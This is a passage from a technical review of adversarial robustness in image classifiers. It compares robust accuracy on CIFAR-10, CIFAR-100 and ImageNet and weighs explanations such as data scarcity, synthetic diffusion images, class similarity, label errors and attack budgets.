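The CIFAR-100 network overfits slightly less than the CIFAR-10 network in percentage points, but considerably more as a share of its best score, as one would expect with a tenth of the images per class. However, the ImageNet network lost by far the most robust accuracy, even though ImageNet has more than twice as many images per class as CIFAR-100 and 25 times as many in total. The ImageNet figure is rough, because the error varied by 8.87 points over the last five epochs (passes through the training set),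 but the network also lost most of its robust accuracy under an L2 budget. The number of images per class therefore does not by itself explain robust overfitting.

Published scores mostly avoid this loss because researchers use the version of the network saved at its best epoch, a practice called early stopping. Early stopping alone brought plain PGD training level with TRADES on CIFAR-10, at 43.2% robust error against 43.4%. But a network that must stop early cannot benefit from longer training. Rice and colleagues tried the standard remedies, including penalizing large weights, blanking out patches of the training images, and blending pairs of images. Only adding unlabelled images clearly beat early stopping, and even then the results fluctuated from epoch to epoch.

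In *Can overfitted deep neural networks in adversarial training generalize?*, Shi, Liu and Cao (2024) proved that a network can fit its training images perfectly under attack and still be robust on new ones if the classes are well separated, the data are good enough and the budget is small enough. The proof constructs such networks but does not show that training would find them. They also conclude that some gap between robust accuracy on training and test data is unavoidable.

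### Synthetic images from a diffusion model

Carmon and colleagues needed a collection of 80 million pictures to draw on, but a generative model can produce new images without one. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images, and once trained it can turn pure noise into a new image step by step. In *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023) used a 2022 diffusion model design called EDM to generate up to 50 million training images. For the CIFAR datasets and SVHN, the model learned only from the training images of the dataset in question.

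EDM is class-conditional, so each image it generates is labeled with the class that was requested, such as "horse". To make each set of 1 million images for the CIFAR datasets, Wang and colleagues generated 5 million, scored them with an ordinarily trained network, and kept the top 20% in each class. For larger sets, and for the other datasets, they kept every image. Each training batch mixed real and synthetic images in a fixed ratio, which on CIFAR was 3 to 7 for the sets of 1 million and 2 to 8 for larger sets.

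They counted an epoch as 50,000 images regardless of the size of the synthetic set, so a larger set made the images more varied without making an epoch longer. In a 400-epoch run with 1 million synthetic images, the network trained on each synthetic image about 14 times and on each real image 120 times. In their largest run, 2,000 epochs with 50 million synthetic images, it trained on each synthetic image fewer than two times on average and on each real image 400 times. At the speed they report, that run took about two weeks on eight GPUs.

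The effect on robust overfitting was dramatic. They trained a WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10 for 400 epochs with different numbers of synthetic images and measured robust accuracy under AutoAttack:

| Synthetic images | Best robust accuracy | Change by the last epoch |
|---|---|---|
| none | 54.37 | −9.08 |
| 50,000 | 55.71 | −6.86 |
| 100,000 | 58.85 | −5.43 |
| 200,000 | 59.91 | −0.80 |
| 500,000 | 62.76 | +0.01 |
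| 1 million | 63.35 | +0.15 |
| 5 million | 64.05 | 0.00 |
| 50 million | 64.53 | −0.02 |

The first 500,000 synthetic images eliminated the overfitting and added 8.4 points. The next 49.5 million added 1.8 points. Wang and colleagues suggest that a network of this size cannot make use of more images.

Longer training improves robust accuracy once overfitting is gone. With 20 million synthetic images, extending training from 400 to 2,400 epochs raised robust accuracy from 63.69% to 67.31%. Without synthetic images, doubling training from 400 to 800 epochs lowered robust accuracy. Much of the benefit of synthetic data on CIFAR-10 therefore comes from the long training it makes possible.

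The next table gives clean / robust accuracy on all four datasets at a budget of 8/255. The models trained without synthetic images are earlier ones that Wang and colleagues used for comparison, so some of the first gain in each row comes from other changes in training.

| Dataset and network | No synthetic images | 1 million | 50 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-70-16 | 85.29 / 57.14 | 91.98 / 65.54 | 93.25 / 70.69 |
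| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-70-16 | 60.86 / 30.03 | 70.21 / 38.69 | 75.22 / 42.67 |
| SVHN, WideResNet-28-10 | 92.87 / 56.83 | 95.19 / 61.85 | 95.56 / 64.01 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, WideResNet-28-10 | 51.56 / 21.56 | 53.62 / 23.40 | not run |

For Tiny-ImageNet, they also used an EDM generator trained on all of ImageNet to make images of only Tiny-ImageNet's 200 classes. One million of these images raised the scores to 65.19 / 31.30.

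At the time, the two CIFAR models beat every RobustBench entry on their datasets, including those trained on extra real images. Huang, Chen and Lin (2026), in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, still treat the recipe as the state-of-the-art framework for adversarial training and arguably the best remedy for robust overfitting.

These results weaken one version of the data explanation. Schmidt and colleagues' theorem limits what any learning method can do with $n$ examples. Training a generator on those examples and then a classifier on its output is also such a method, so the same limit would apply to it. On CIFAR-10, this two-stage method reached 70.69% robust accuracy from the same 50,000 images that had earlier given 57.14%. Those images must therefore have contained enough information to reach about 70%, which the older training methods failed to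 extract. Nobody knows how much of the apparent data shortage on CIFAR-100 is also due to training methods.

### The gain per image on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100

For the large network, the first million synthetic images came with a gain of 8.4 points on CIFAR-10 and 8.7 on CIFAR-100. The next 49 million came with gains of 5.2 and 4.0 points, or 0.11 and 0.08 points per million images. The corresponding rate for the smaller WideResNet-28-10 was also lower on CIFAR-100, at 0.06 points compared with 0.08 on CIFAR-10.

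The rates overstate the value of the images on both datasets, because the runs with 50 million images were also four or five times as long and used larger batches. In the CIFAR-10 experiment with a fixed schedule, going from 1 to 50 million images added only 1.2 points, compared with 3.8 points when the schedule also changed. Wang and colleagues did not repeat that experiment on CIFAR-100, so the effect of the images alone is unknown there.

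Relative to its starting score, CIFAR-100 improved more than CIFAR-10. Its gain of 4.0 points is a 10% improvement on 38.69%, while CIFAR-10's gain of 5.2 points is an 8% improvement on 65.54%. Still, synthetic images did not close the gap between the two datasets, which was 27.1 points without them, 26.9 with 1 million and 28.0 with 50 million.

One reason synthetic images might help less when the generator has only 500 real images per class to learn from is that their quality might be lower. The usual measure of quality is the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the overall statistics of generated and real images, and lower is better. Quality matters for robustness. On CIFAR-10, a WideResNet-28-10 reached 63.35% robust accuracy with 1 million EDM images and 63.38% with 100 million images from an older diffusion model.

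The quality of generated images may have been an even bigger obstacle on CIFAR-100. The older model had an FID of 3.28 on CIFAR-10 and 5.58 on CIFAR-100, and EDM lowered these to 1.82 and 2.09. With 1 million generated images, the robust accuracy of WideResNet-70-16 was 1.3 points higher on CIFAR-10 and 4.1 points higher on CIFAR-100 than with the older recipe, although the new training runs were half as long.

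By this measure EDM's CIFAR-100 images are now almost as good as its CIFAR-10 images. But FID is computed over all classes together, so a generator could match the overall statistics of CIFAR-100 and still produce little variety within a class, for instance by making small variations on that class's 500 training images. FID would hardly detect this, because it compares the generated images with those same training images. Such images would enlarge the training set but add little new information about the class.

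The other possible limit is the accuracy of the labels. If the generator is asked for a maple tree and produces something closer to an oak, the classifier trains on a wrong label. The generator has 500 training images of each kind of tree, fewer than it has for each CIFAR-10 class. The network that scored the generated images to select the best 20% was also less accurate on CIFAR-100, at 80.47% on real test images compared with 96.15% for its CIFAR-10 counterpart. The sets of 50 million images were not filtered, so mislabeled images stayed in.

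Wang and colleagues don't report how often a generated CIFAR-100 image fails to match its requested class, so this remains a plausible suspicion. Some evidence suggests that the damage from wrong labels would be limited. On SVHN, Carmon and colleagues lost less than a point by replacing true labels with guessed ones. But ten digits are much easier to tell apart than a hundred kinds of object, so their guesses were probably more accurate than guesses on CIFAR-100 would be.

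### Testing the explanation

If the number of images per class were the main cause, equalising it should close much of the gap. Two runs by Wang and colleagues come close to testing this. Both trained a WideResNet-28-10 for 400 epochs with the same batch size and 10,000 synthetic images per class, which is 100,000 images for CIFAR-10 and 1 million for CIFAR-100. Robust accuracy was 58.85% on CIFAR-10 and 35.65% on CIFAR-100, a gap of 23.2 points. With 1 million synthetic images for each dataset, the gap was 27.7 points, so equalising the number of synthetic images per class reduced it by about a sixth.

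Even the CIFAR-10 network trained without synthetic images, on only 5,000 images per class, scored 18.7 points higher than this CIFAR-100 network, which had 10,500 per class.

Someone who favours the data explanation can answer that synthetic images are a poor substitute for real ones, because the CIFAR-100 generator was trained on only 500 real images per class. Results on Tiny-ImageNet, which also has 500 images per class, support this answer. Adding a million synthetic images from a generator trained on Tiny-ImageNet alone raised robust accuracy by 1.8 points. Adding a million from a generator trained on ImageNet, which has more than twice as many images per class and five times as many classes, raised it by 9.7 points.

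That difference is the best evidence in these experiments that a lack of real images lowers robust accuracy, but the evidence has weaknesses. Tiny-ImageNet is a subset of ImageNet, so the larger generator may have learned from the originals of some test images. The mix of real and synthetic images also differed between the two runs. And having only 500 real images per class does not set a fixed limit on how much a generator can help, since a million synthetic images came with a gain of almost 9 points on CIFAR-100.

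SVHN fits this explanation less well. It has about 7,300 training images per class, more than CIFAR-10, and its clean accuracy is higher. Yet a WideResNet-28-10 trained with 50 million synthetic images had a robust accuracy of 64.01% on SVHN, while the same network had 67.17% on CIFAR-10 at the same budget. It kept 67% of its clean accuracy under attack on SVHN and 73% on CIFAR-10. Carmon and colleagues found that more images help on SVHN too, but something other than the number per class makes its images easier to attack than CIFAR-10's.

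ImageNet may not be another counterexample, even though it has about a quarter as many images per class as CIFAR-10 and almost the same retention. The ImageNet attacker is limited to perturbations of 4/255, half the CIFAR-10 limit. If the limit were 8/255 for ImageNet too, the order of the three datasets by retention might match their order by images per class.

Comparing ImageNet scores over time avoids the problem of unequal budgets. Retention has risen 29 points since 2019 at a constant budget and with the same number of images per class. Some of the models behind this rise may have gained from pretraining on other datasets, and researchers have more recently added synthetic images on ImageNet as well. Still, having 1,300 images per class evidently did not limit retention to its 2019 level.

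The opposite test is to remove images from CIFAR-10 until it has as few per class as CIFAR-100. Schmidt and colleagues trained on class-balanced subsets of CIFAR-10 and found that reaching a given robust accuracy took many more images than reaching the same clean accuracy. They published the results as curves, used networks that are small by current standards, measured robustness with a 20-step PGD attack, and ran no CIFAR-100 experiment for comparison.

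*Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019) started with only 4,000 labelled CIFAR-10 images, or 400 per class if the sample was balanced, which is close to CIFAR-100's 500. Adding unlabelled images raised robust accuracy by 21.7%, over 95% of the gain from adding the same number of labelled images. If that figure means percentage points, reducing CIFAR-10 to about CIFAR-100's number of images per class lowers robust accuracy by more than 20 points, which is most of the 27-point gap between the two datasets.

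The 20-point loss is the strongest evidence for the data explanation, but the experiment reduced both the number of images per class and the total number of images. It left the network with 4,000 images in total, whereas a CIFAR-100 network has 50,000. Much of what a network learns, such as how to recognise edges, textures and fur, is useful for many classes, and a CIFAR-100 network can learn it from all 50,000 images. The 20-point loss therefore probably overstates what CIFAR-100 loses by having few images per class. A fairer test would keep 500 images of each CIFAR-10 class, train a generator on those 5,000 alone, and compare the result with ten CIFAR-100 classes treated the same way. Both networks would then have the same number of images, in total and per class, so any remaining gap would have to come from the classes themselves.

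## The case that the classes are too many and too similar

Giving CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 the same number of synthetic images per class closed only about a sixth of the gap in robust accuracy between them, so some of the gap probably comes from the classes themselves. Many of CIFAR-100's hundred classes look alike, including five kinds of tree.

### Why an extra class helps the attacker

The attacks behind robust accuracy are untargeted, which means that they succeed if the image ends up in any wrong class. How close an image is to failing depends on its margin,

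$$m(x) = f(x)_y - \max_{c \neq y} f(x)_c,$$

which is the score of the correct class $y$ minus the score of its best rival. The attack succeeds when it pushes the margin below zero. An extra class adds one more candidate to the maximum. If all the other scores stay the same, the maximum can rise but cannot fall, so the margin can only shrink or stay where it was.

A toy model, which does not describe real networks, illustrates how large this effect would be if only the number of classes mattered. Suppose that an attacker can push an image into each wrong class with the same probability $p$, independently of the others. With $K$ classes, the retention is then $(1-p)^{K-1}$. The CIFAR-10 leader in Bunzel's table has a retention of 80%, which gives a $p$ of about 2.4%. The model then predicts a retention of $0.8^{11}$, or about 9%, for 100 classes and $0.8^{111}$, or almost zero, for 1,000 classes.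 The leaders' actual retentions in the same table are 60% on CIFAR-100 and 79% on ImageNet. The smaller budget on ImageNet explains some of the difference there, but CIFAR-100 has the same budget as CIFAR-10, and the prediction is still 51 points too low.

Both assumptions are wrong for real classes. An attacker who can turn a maple into an oak can probably turn it into a willow too, but the image still counts as only one error. Some rivals are also easier targets than others, since a maple is much closer to an oak than to a bus. Four rivals with a 12% chance each, and 95 with no chance, would give the same 60% retention as CIFAR-100. A few similar classes could therefore cause most of the drop in robust accuracy.

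Measurements inside a network support this picture. The last layer of a standard classifier compares the image's features (the list of numbers that the earlier layers compute) with one reference vector per class. A smaller angle between the two tends to give a higher score. Kai Wang measured these angles for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet in *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026). The angle averaged 66.8° for the correct class and 90.0° for the wrong classes, where the standard deviation was only 3.0°. An angle of 90° means no similarity, so most of the 999 wrong classes are hardly rivals to the correct one.

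These figures also give a less extreme estimate of the effect of the number of classes. If the angles to the wrong classes were independent draws from a normal distribution, the closest wrong class would on average be at about 86° with 9 wrong classes, 82° with 99 and 80° with 999. The margin between it and the correct class would shrink from 19° to 16° to 13°, so going from 10 classes to 1,000 would reduce the margin by less than a third. In practice the closest wrong class can be much closer than this, because similar classes have similar reference vectors.

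Kai Wang also argues that telling similar classes apart makes a network easier to attack. The standard last layer reacts strongly to small differences in the features, which helps it separate an oak from a maple but also amplifies an attacker's changes. A last layer that measures the straight-line distance to each class's average reacts less, but one such design lost a lot of accuracy on CIFAR-100. If this trade-off is general, a dataset with many similar classes pushes the network towards the more sensitive design. The evidence that less sensitive last layers are more robust is weaker. It includes an ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network with a distance-based last layer that kept high accuracy under a gradient attack, but gradient attacks used alone have often overstated robustness.

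### Networks trained on fewer classes

Several groups have tested the effect of class count by training on part of a dataset. *Towards Understanding Adversarial Examples Systematically* (2019) reports that ordinarily trained networks became easier to attack as the number of classes rose in subsets of MNIST, SVHN and CIFAR-10. *Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples* (2020) describes nine MNIST classifiers, ranging from one for the digits 0 and 1 to one for all ten digits. The researchers tuned them to similar clean accuracy, so that any difference under attack would come from robustness. Accuracy under a one-step attack still fell as they added digits, regardless of the total number of training images.

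However, ordinarily trained networks may be a poor guide to adversarially trained ones. Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich (2025) trained both kinds on ImageNet and on ImageNet-100, a subset with 100 of its classes, and give the accuracies in the appendix of *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality*. Under an L2 attack with a budget of 0.25, an ordinary ResNet-50 kept 58% of its correct answers on ImageNet-100 and 34% on ImageNet. Adversarial training at that budget almost eliminated the difference, as the network then kept 93% on ImageNet-100 and 91% on ImageNet.

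The table gives clean / robust accuracy for three adversarially trained networks at the two smallest budgets. Each network was attacked at the budget used in its training.

| Network and L2 budget | ImageNet-100 | ImageNet | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, 0.25 | 79.28 / 73.60 | 74.13 / 67.42 | 93% → 91% |
| ResNet-50, 0.5 | 77.16 / 68.44 | 73.17 / 64.23 | 89% → 88% |
| Wide ResNet-50-2, 0.25 | 80.22 / 74.88 | 76.22 / 69.82 | 93% → 92% |
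| Wide ResNet-50-2, 0.5 | 79.92 / 72.40 | 75.11 / 66.70 | 91% → 89% |
| VGG-16, 0.25 | 80.02 / 74.56 | 68.49 / 61.57 | 93% → 90% |
| VGG-16, 0.5 | 78.62 / 69.46 | 68.32 / 59.29 | 88% → 87% |

With ten times as many classes, robust accuracy is 4 to 6 points lower for the two residual networks and 10 to 13 points lower for VGG-16, an older design. Nearly all of that loss comes from lower clean accuracy. Retention falls by only 1 to 3 points, compared with a gap of about 20 points between the leading CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 models.

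ImageNet and ImageNet-100 have about the same number of images per class, so a shortage per class can't explain the drop in robust accuracy. But ImageNet-100 has about a tenth as many images in total, and with the same number of epochs its networks also had about a tenth as many weight updates. Both differences should hurt the ImageNet-100 networks, so the comparison probably understates how much the extra classes lower robust accuracy.

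The budgets are also very small. An L2 change of 0.5, spread evenly over the 150,528 values of an ImageNet image, moves each value by a third of one colour step. Every network keeps about 90% of its correct answers under so weak an attack, which leaves little room for retention to differ. The appendix also covers budgets of 1 and 3, but those ImageNet figures look unreliable. At a budget of 3, ResNet-50 loses 3 points and a wider network loses 24, so some of the networks may have been tested with a weaker attack than the one used in their training. This casts some doubt on the results at smaller budgets too.

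A larger effect appears with certified training, which produces networks whose robustness can be proved. Verified-robust accuracy is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and provably keeps classifying correctly under any attack within the budget. It is a lower bound on robust accuracy, while AutoAttack gives an upper bound. *Unlocking Deterministic Robustness Certification on ImageNet* (2023) shuffled the 1,000 ImageNet classes, took the first 100, 200 and so on up to 1,000, and trained a new network on each subset at an L2 budget of 1. Going from 100 to 1,000 classes lowered an ordinary network's accuracy by 10%, and lowered both the clean and verified-robust accuracy of the certified network by 30%.

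The researchers suggest that the cause is the width of the boundaries. A network that resists every change up to $\varepsilon$ needs a gap of $2\varepsilon$ between any two regions with different labels. With more classes, it is harder to fit these gaps between real images. This would explain why the loss is larger at a budget of 1 than in the experiments of Klabunde and colleagues, although certified training also constrains a network much more tightly than adversarial training does.

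In both studies, having more classes lowers the robust network's accuracy on unaltered images about as much as its accuracy under attack. This is consistent with adversarial training lowering accuracy on unaltered images more on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10, but it doesn't explain why CIFAR-100 models also lose a larger share of their correct answers under attack.

Taking a random subset of the classes also tends to leave each class with fewer similar ones. ImageNet has more than a hundred breeds of dog, and a random tenth of its classes contains only about a dozen of them. Neither study can therefore separate the effect of the number of classes from the effect of their similarity.

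The researchers also trained certified networks with a loss called EMMA in place of TRADES. EMMA penalises the worst case for every wrong class at once, so the comparison shows whether better training against all the wrong classes helps. The table gives clean / verified-robust accuracy for one network design at an L2 budget of 36/255.

| Dataset | Classes | TRADES | EMMA | Change in verified-robust accuracy |
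|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 79.6 / 66.2 | 80.4 / 66.3 | +0.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 57.8 / 37.3 | 54.2 / 37.8 | +0.5 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 200 | 45.8 / 28.8 | 43.6 / 30.0 | +1.2 |

The gain grows with the number of classes, as one would expect if ordinary robust training neglects some of the competing classes. But it is tiny compared with the gaps between the datasets, and it comes with lower clean accuracy on the two harder ones. A simpler network in the same study gained 0.4, 1.0 and 0.8 points, a less regular pattern.

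### Merging similar classes

If a few similar classes cause most of the drop in robust accuracy, merging them should help more than removing classes at random. CIFAR-100 groups its classes into 20 superclasses of five. *Improving Hierarchical Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2021) lists some of these, such as people (baby, boy, girl, man and woman), trees (maple, oak, palm, pine and willow) and aquatic mammals (beaver, dolphin, otter, seal and whale). Each class therefore has four close neighbors and 95 more distant ones. CIFAR-10 has only two such groups, six animals and four vehicles, and only a few of its pairs, such as cat and dog or car and truck, are as similar as the classes within a CIFAR-100 superclass.

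The study counts an attack as a success only if it moves an image into a different superclass, so a maple misclassified as an oak doesn't count because both are trees. This separates errors between similar classes from other errors without changing the data. Training on the 20 superclasses instead gives results that are harder to interpret, because each label then has 2,500 images instead of 500. A network trained this way might be more robust because its classes are more distinct or because it has more images per label.

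Restricted ImageNet has the same problem to a greater degree. *Adversarial Robustness* (2020), a study of pretraining, uses a version with 10 superclasses made from 190 ImageNet classes, at the full 224×224 resolution. It leaves out the other 810 classes, and each label has roughly 25,000 images, about 19 times as many as an ImageNet class. The researchers used it because training on all of ImageNet required too much compute. High robust accuracy on it would be weak evidence about whether similar classes make the full dataset hard.

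*Robustness from Simple Classifiers* (2020) avoids some of these difficulties by changing only the labels and keeping the images and the test the same. The researchers chose one CIFAR-10 class and merged some of the others into a single class called "other", so that the network had between 2 and 10 labels. They counted an attack as a success only if it moved an image into or out of the chosen class, so having more labels did not in itself give an attack more ways to succeed. They repeated this with 20 random orderings of the classes.

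Robust accuracy fell significantly but unevenly as the number of labels rose. Reducing the labels from 10 to 6 made little difference, while reducing them to 4 or 2 made the network much more robust. If that pattern continues beyond 10 labels, the first few extra labels cause much of the loss in robust accuracy, and going from 10 to 100 would reduce it less than the toy model predicts. People can't test this on CIFAR-10 because it has only 10 classes.

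However, a newer experiment suggests that training with more classes can improve robustness. *Feature Averaging* (2024) trained ResNet-18 networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10, some with all ten labels and some with only two, each covering five of the original classes. It compared them on the two-label task by adding up the ten-label network's scores for one group of five classes and subtracting its scores for the other. The ten-label networks were more robust under PGD on both datasets. The proposed explanation is that gradient descent tends to blend the patterns of all images that share a label into one average pattern, which is easy to attack, and that more detailed labels prevent this blending.

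The two results can both be true, because one experiment singles out a single class and the other splits the classes into equal halves. Together they suggest that adding labels creates more classes to confuse with one another, but also gives the network more information about what distinguishes the images. Merging CIFAR-100's trees into one class would remove the confusion between oaks and maples, but it might also make the network worse at telling trees from everything else.

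### Whether the classes are far enough apart

The explanation so far depends on similar classes being too close together for a classifier to withstand attacks. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) measured the distance between classes in four image datasets (MNIST, CIFAR-10, SVHN and a version of Restricted ImageNet). They call a dataset $r$-separated if any two images from different classes are at least $2r$ apart. In all four datasets, $r$ was far larger than the usual attack budget $\varepsilon$.

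They then proved that a perfectly accurate and perfectly robust classifier exists for any such dataset. For each class $c$, let the score be

$$f(x)_c = \frac{1}{r}\,\mathrm{dist}(x, c),$$

the distance from $x$ to the nearest possible image of class $c$ in units of $r$, and choose the class with the lowest score. An image of class $y$ has a score of 0 for $y$ and at least 2 for every other class. A change smaller than $r$ can move each score by less than 1. The score for $y$ therefore stays below 1 and all the others stay above 1, so the classifier's answer doesn't change. The number of classes appears nowhere in the argument. They also built neural networks that were both accurate and robust on some of these datasets, as a proof of concept.

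Other researchers' measurements on CIFAR-10 agree with this. In *Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification with a Test-time Attacker*, Dai, Ding and colleagues (2023) found that the average L2 distance from an image to the nearest image of another class ranges from 8.2 for deer to 10.9 for trucks. If an attacker can turn two CIFAR images into the same picture by changing each pixel value by at most 8/255, the images are at most $\sqrt{3072}\times 16/255$, or about 3.5, apart. Even the average for deer is more than twice that distance.

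Dai and colleagues also calculated the lowest error that any classifier could have under attack on a fixed set of images. They start from groups of images, each from a different class, that an attacker could turn into one and the same picture. Whatever the classifier answers for that picture, it can be right about only one of them. If $q_v$ is the probability that the classifier is right about image $v$ under attack, and $p_v$ is the weight of that image in the dataset, the best possible robust accuracy is

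$$\max_q \sum_v p_v q_v \quad \text{subject to} \quad q_v \ge 0 \ \text{ and } \ \sum_{v \in e} q_v \le 1 \ \text{ for every such group } e.$$

The number of classes could lower robust accuracy even for the best possible classifier. If any two of three images from different classes can be perturbed into the same picture, but not all three, the classifier can be right half the time on each. If all three can become the same picture, it can be right only a third of the time on average. With 100 classes, up to 100 images, one from each class, could become the same picture.

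Collisions among three or more images almost never affect the limit on robust accuracy. At an L2 budget of 3, six times RobustBench's, the CIFAR-10 training set has 3 million colliding groups of three and 10 million of four, but including them did not change the calculated limit. Groups larger than pairs made no difference on the CIFAR-100 training set either. At the budgets used in practice, the lowest possible error on CIFAR-10 is close to zero.

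Trained networks fall far short of this limit. Dai and colleagues trained a WideResNet-28-10 with TRADES on only three CIFAR-10 classes (plane, bird and ship). Its error under attack stayed around 60% at a budget where the best possible error is near zero and random guessing gives 67%. The shortfall was much larger than earlier researchers had found for two classes, which suggests that current training methods work less well as classes are added, even when the classes are far apart. Larger networks helped only at an L2 budget of 1, the smallest in that comparison. Leaving out the images that even a perfect classifier must get wrong did not help.

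These errors were on the training images, so a lack of data cannot explain them. But the budgets were at least twice RobustBench's, and at the standard 8/255 Schmidt and colleagues had no trouble fitting the CIFAR-10 training set under attack. At ordinary budgets the difficulty appears on new images, where the existence proof helps little. The classifier of Yang and colleagues measures the distance to every possible image of a class, and nobody has all those images. If only the training images are available for comparison, a new photograph of a deer may well be closer to a bird against a similar background than to any deer. Likewise, in the two-class Gaussian problem of Schmidt and colleagues, a robust classifier exists but no method can find it from too few examples. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) similarly concludes that, for networks with provable robustness, the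 difficulty lies in learning robust classifiers that generalise, and that the amount of training data matters a great deal.

Yang and colleagues also did not measure CIFAR-100 or the full ImageNet. One of their four datasets was Restricted ImageNet, which merges similar classes, so the separation measured there doesn't show how far apart two breeds of dog are.

Pixel distance is an odd measure of how similar two classes are. When Dai and colleagues calculated the best possible error for each pair of CIFAR-10 classes at a budget of 4, only a few pairs had a high error. Bird and deer had the highest, followed by bird and frog and by frog and deer. Cat and dog, the pair most people would name, was not among them. Birds, deer and frogs are probably close in pixel values because their photographs share backgrounds and colours. Oaks and maples may be far apart in pixel values and still hard to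 tell apart, because a network must rely on small details to distinguish them, and an attacker can change those details most easily. The pixel distances therefore show that similar classes don't make robustness impossible on the datasets measured, but similar classes may still make it harder to learn.

### Wrong labels and human categories

Similar classes are also harder for people to label. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, used an algorithm to flag suspicious labels in ten test sets and then asked people to check them. They estimate that at least 3.3% of the labels are wrong on average, with about 0.5% wrong in CIFAR-10 and nearly 6% in both CIFAR-100 and ImageNet.

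A model loses a point when it gives the right answer for a mislabelled image, so label errors lower scores on the harder datasets, but the direct effect is small. If the best RobustBench model on each dataset failed on every mislabelled test image, removing those images would raise its robust accuracy from 73.7% to 74.1% on CIFAR-10, from 42.7% to 45.3% on CIFAR-100 and from 59.7% to 63.4% on ImageNet. The gap between the two CIFAR datasets would shrink by about 2 points out of 31, and the gap between CIFAR-10 and ImageNet by about 3 out of 14. These are upper limits, because models sometimes repeat the labellers' mistakes. The best ordinary CIFAR-100 models do so, since their 96% accuracy is higher than a model that was always right would score.

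Errors in the training labels could do more harm in adversarial training than in standard training. Adversarial training teaches the network to give the same answer for every permitted change to an image, so a wrong label applies to every changed version too. ImageNet pictures also often contain several objects, and *Unlocking Deterministic Robustness Certification on ImageNet* identifies this as a limit on robust training with a single label per image. How much either problem lowers robust accuracy is unknown.

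If the classes were inherently ambiguous, people would disagree about them too. Reznik and colleagues compared people with four adversarially trained ImageNet networks. They used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures that two of the networks confidently put in different classes, such as lion and race car. Sixty people then chose between the same two classes, with ten judgements for each picture.

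People mostly agreed with one another. The majority vote of the other nine people predicted a person's choice 85% to 87% of the time, and over 92% of the time when that person felt certain. Each of the four networks agreed with people on 48.6% to 51.3% of the pictures made so that it and another network would disagree. Each picture had two options and the two networks chose different ones, so a person always agreed with exactly one network, and the average over the four networks had to be 50%. The narrow range around that average shows that no network was consistently closer to people than the others.

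The 17 other robust models that Reznik and colleagues tested give a fairer comparison, because nobody had designed the pictures to fool them. These models agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time, while two people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. Models with higher robust accuracy did not agree with people measurably more often. These networks therefore often learn boundaries in the wrong place, even between categories that people can tell apart.

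This is evidence against the idea that the classes are too vague, but it bears only indirectly on robust accuracy. The pictures were not small changes to real photographs, and adversarial training does not directly constrain what a network does far from its training images. The study also used only eight classes, such as golden retriever, container ship and garbage truck, and few of them are alike. It therefore could not show what happens with two breeds of dog, where people might disagree as well.

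## The case that larger images and their attack budgets are the cause

Image size cannot explain the gap between CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, because both have the same image size and are tested with the same attack budget. It could explain part of the gap between CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. An attacker on ImageNet can change 49 times as many colour values as on CIFAR-10, but can change each by only half as much. Whether this makes the ImageNet attacker weaker or stronger depends on how one measures the size of a change.

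### The budget per value and the budget in total

An L-infinity budget of $\varepsilon$ lets all $d$ values move by $\varepsilon$ at once. The L2 norm of that change is

$$\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \varepsilon^2} = \varepsilon\sqrt d.$$

The largest L2 norm a perturbation can have is 1.74 for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and 6.09 for ImageNet at 4/255. ImageNet's budget is therefore half as large per value but 3.5 times as large in L2 norm.

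L2 attack budgets follow nearly the same pattern. RobustBench uses 0.5 on CIFAR-10. Singh, Croce and Hein (2023), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, and Huang and colleagues both use 2 on ImageNet. The last column below gives the change per value if the attacker spreads the whole budget evenly.

| Benchmark | Budget | Largest total change (L2) | Colour steps per value |
|---|---|---|---|
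| CIFAR-10, L-infinity | 8/255 | 1.74 | 8 |
| ImageNet, L-infinity | 4/255 | 6.09 | 4 |
| CIFAR-10, L2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.3 |
| ImageNet, L2 | 2 | 2 | 1.3 |

The L-infinity budget is 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet. ImageNet's budget is smaller per pixel value but allows a larger total change in L2 norm, because its images have more values. Matching CIFAR-10's total would require a budget of about 1.1/255. ImageNet therefore has the easier benchmark if networks respond to the change per value, and the harder one if they respond to the total change.

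### Why vulnerability might grow with the number of values

For a very small change $\delta$, the loss rises by about $\sum_i g_i\delta_i$, where $g_i$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the $i$-th colour value. An L-infinity attacker does best by moving every value by $\varepsilon$ in the direction of its gradient, which raises the loss by

$$\varepsilon\sum_i |g_i|.$$

Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2019), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, worked out how this sum depends on $d$ for a network at the start of training. They assumed random weights, scaled as usual to keep signals at about the same strength from layer to layer, and units that block about half of their inputs. The sum of the squared gradients is then about the same for any input dimension, so each gradient is about $1/\sqrt d$ in size, and the sizes of all $d$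 gradients add up to about $\sqrt d$.

An attack on an ImageNet-sized input would therefore raise the loss 7 times as much as one on a CIFAR-sized input at the same $\varepsilon$. At half the $\varepsilon$, it would raise the loss 3.5 times as much, which is also the ratio of the total budgets. Schmidt and colleagues' estimate of the number of training examples needed for robustness also grows with $\sqrt d$, but for a different reason.

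Training changes the gradients, and adversarial training works directly against a large sum of their absolute values. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues report that this sum still grew with dimension after both ordinary and robust training, but that stronger regularisation weakened the growth. The growth also comes from how people build networks, not from the images. For example, if we enlarge an image by replacing each pixel with a $b \times b$ block of copies, a network that first averages each block has $b^2$ times as many gradient values, each $b^2$ times smaller, so their sum does not grow.

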